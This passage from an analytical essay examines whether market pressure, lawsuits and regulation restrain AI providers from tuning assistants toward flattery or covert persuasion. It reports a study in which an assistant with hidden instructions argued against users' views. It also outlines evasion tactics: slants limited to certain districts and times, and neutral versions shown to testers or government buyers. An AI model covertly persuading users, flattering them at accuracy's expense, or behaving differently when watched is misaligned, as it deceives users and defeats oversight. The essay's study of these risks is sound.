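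The tuning can stay profitable even when customers detect bad advice, if few of them cancel. In the earlier invented example, only a tenth of the subscribers who found out about bad advice cancelled, so L was 0.1. At that value, the provider loses only 0.6% of its revenue even if customers detect 80% of the errors, which is well below what the tuning earns.

The figure of 0.074 comes from warmth training on older models and from question sets chosen to be difficult, so tuning for sales or politics could add many more errors or almost none. L also varies. One fabricated court case reported in the newspapers may cost a provider more than a thousand errors that customers ignore, and customers have less reason to leave if every rival has tuned its model in the same way. L could even be negative where people enjoy the flattery that causes the errors. The inequality also leaves out timing, although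 extra sales appear within days and lost trust may take a year to show. It doesn't include fines, lawsuits, harm to people who aren't customers, or anything an owner values besides revenue.

It also assumes that every customer gets the same model.

### Different models for different customers

Suppose half of a provider's revenue comes from businesses that detect 80% of the added errors and half from consumers who detect 10%, with the other numbers as before. If everyone gets the tuned model, the provider gains 2% of its revenue and loses about 3.3%, so it doesn't release the model. If only the consumers get it, the provider gains 1% and loses less than 0.4%, so it does. The businesses' error detection therefore protects consumers only when the provider has to serve both groups with the same model.

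OpenAI's revenue is divided in about these proportions. Using the invented numbers, selective tuning would be worth about $63 million on revenue of $10 billion a quarter. This isn't evidence that OpenAI tunes its models selectively, but a provider under financial pressure would notice that much money.

A provider could do this with the adapters, instructions and re-ranking described earlier, or with a separate persona for each product. Companies already vary their models for good reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, whose model has extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Meta tuned the characters on its social networks separately from its general models.

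Several things make it harder to keep two groups of customers apart than the arithmetic suggests:

- The same person may use the business version at work and the free one at home, and employees often paste work into personal accounts.
- Anyone can pay for both versions and compare them. Meta's special Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena came to light because the public version didn't match it.
- Each extra version needs its own testing, and a provider that skips it may miss a habit that has spread from sales talk to medical advice. A separate large model also takes up hardware that could otherwise serve everybody.
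- Users often manage to extract hidden instructions. After the episode in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's.

Comparison works less well against a slant that appears only at certain times or places. A model's standing instructions usually include the date and sometimes the user's location, so a provider could in principle make it favor one side in a few districts during the month before an election. Someone who tested the model in the spring, or from another state, would miss the slant. Whether a provider would take the risk depends partly on how much influence it expected to gain.

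### What covert persuasion would gain

Velez and colleagues ran the best test of this so far. They used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to build an assistant that resembled ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used it for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

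The first group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
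|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in points | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error, in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on support for the payment could easily be zero. On the fuller three-question scale, it barely reached statistical significance in a test for movement in the intended direction only.

Much of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income because it touches on work, money and AI, and few people hold firm views on it. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

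The argument's rarity only partly explains its small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter it moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who used the assistant in ways that offered more openings for persuasion had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but moved no further. The covert assistant wrote a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. In other experiments, persuasion closely follows the number of claims, so this difference in length may explain much of the difference in effect.

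Timing also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This group is self-selected, but the result fits the rapid fading found elsewhere.

Users given the modified assistant rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than did people who had the unmodified version throughout, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points. They sent about as many messages as the others, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so it is unclear how many would otherwise have left. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which probably made them more watchful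 than ordinary customers.

A mild, subtle slant had little influence and made the product less attractive, which is some of the best evidence for the market-restraint view. A more forceful slant might drive people away faster. When the researchers replayed the opening messages of the covert conversations with the open instructions, a reward model that stands in for users' preferences scored the replies 0.41 standard deviations lower.

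Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The assistant was instructed to persuade but not trained to, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training could make it more persuasive, though it wouldn't make people bring up basic income more often. The assistant also always disagreed with users. Persuasion that reinforced users' existing views would be harder to notice and might please them, so a party that wanted to harden its supporters' views rather than win over opponents could face a much smaller trade-off.

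Selling differs from political persuasion because customers raise the subject themselves, for example by asking which kettle to buy. A political campaign would have to work its message into conversations about something else. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in only 0.01% did users ask whom to vote for, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. OpenAI, meanwhile, tells advertisers that people use ChatGPT when they are comparing options or close to a decision. Providers and regulators would learn much more about the commercial temptation to make models persuasive from an experiment like this one that tested products instead of policies.

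An owner with political aims might still value a shift of one percentage point, because it could decide a close election and a large provider reaches far more voters than any campaign does. But the owner would risk being exposed for an effect that might be zero, and might do better by buying advertisements.

### Lawsuits

Customers can punish only the faults they notice, but a court can order a company to hand over records, which could reveal tuning that no user would have detected. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demanded documents on the company's advertising, on how it keeps users engaged and on sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

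On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had sued the company earlier that month. The eight states accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults, and Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young people, including break reminders and parental controls, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't rule out a small number of very heavy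 users, the users the suits are about.

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that state attorneys general may call it an unfair practice to design a product for approval at the expense of accuracy and release it without adequate tests. Under this theory, tuning for approval could be an offence in itself, though no court has ruled on these claims. The argument is easier to make if the company knew that approval and accuracy were in conflict. Both sides could use OpenAI's admission that it released the flattering GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy.

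Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle with nearly every state over children's safety, which is close to two quarters of OpenAI's revenue. States can also use consumer protection law to enforce a company's own promises. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after saying that advertisers don't, a state could sue over the false statement without having to prove that any particular answer was wrong.

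### Laws and purchasing rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect even if it wasn't their objective, so a company can't avoid the ban by saying that it only trained on ratings. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

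The ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover most everyday tuning. An assistant that persuades someone to buy a slightly more expensive kettle is almost certainly legal under it, and the Act's preamble says that lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. But where the ban does apply, the maximum fine of 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, could make tuning unprofitable. In the invented example with inattentive customers, tuning brought in a net 1.3% of revenue a year. A 7% fine would outweigh that gain if the provider expected to be fined more often than about once every five and a half years.

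An executive order of July 2025 directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and guidance from the White House budget office that December required them to write both principles into their contracts. Under these principles, a developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the rules, the supplier may have to pay for its removal.

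This gives a provider a direct financial reason to avoid a political slant, or at least one that the government dislikes. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers, so a supplier might expect officials to look harder for a left-leaning slant than for a right-leaning one. The rules cover only what agencies buy, so a company willing to maintain two versions could sell a neutral one to the government and a slanted one to everybody else.

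### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model, but they have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Throughout 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

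European rules have narrowed the difference between business models. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for the most capable general models requires companies to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

All these documents cover severe, large-scale harm. A company could stay well below a threshold for dangerous persuasive power while making its model slightly more flattering each quarter, or steering 2% more customers towards an upgrade. The closest thing to a rule against this is OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to let behaviour problems block a release. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to reject changes that improve its own metrics.
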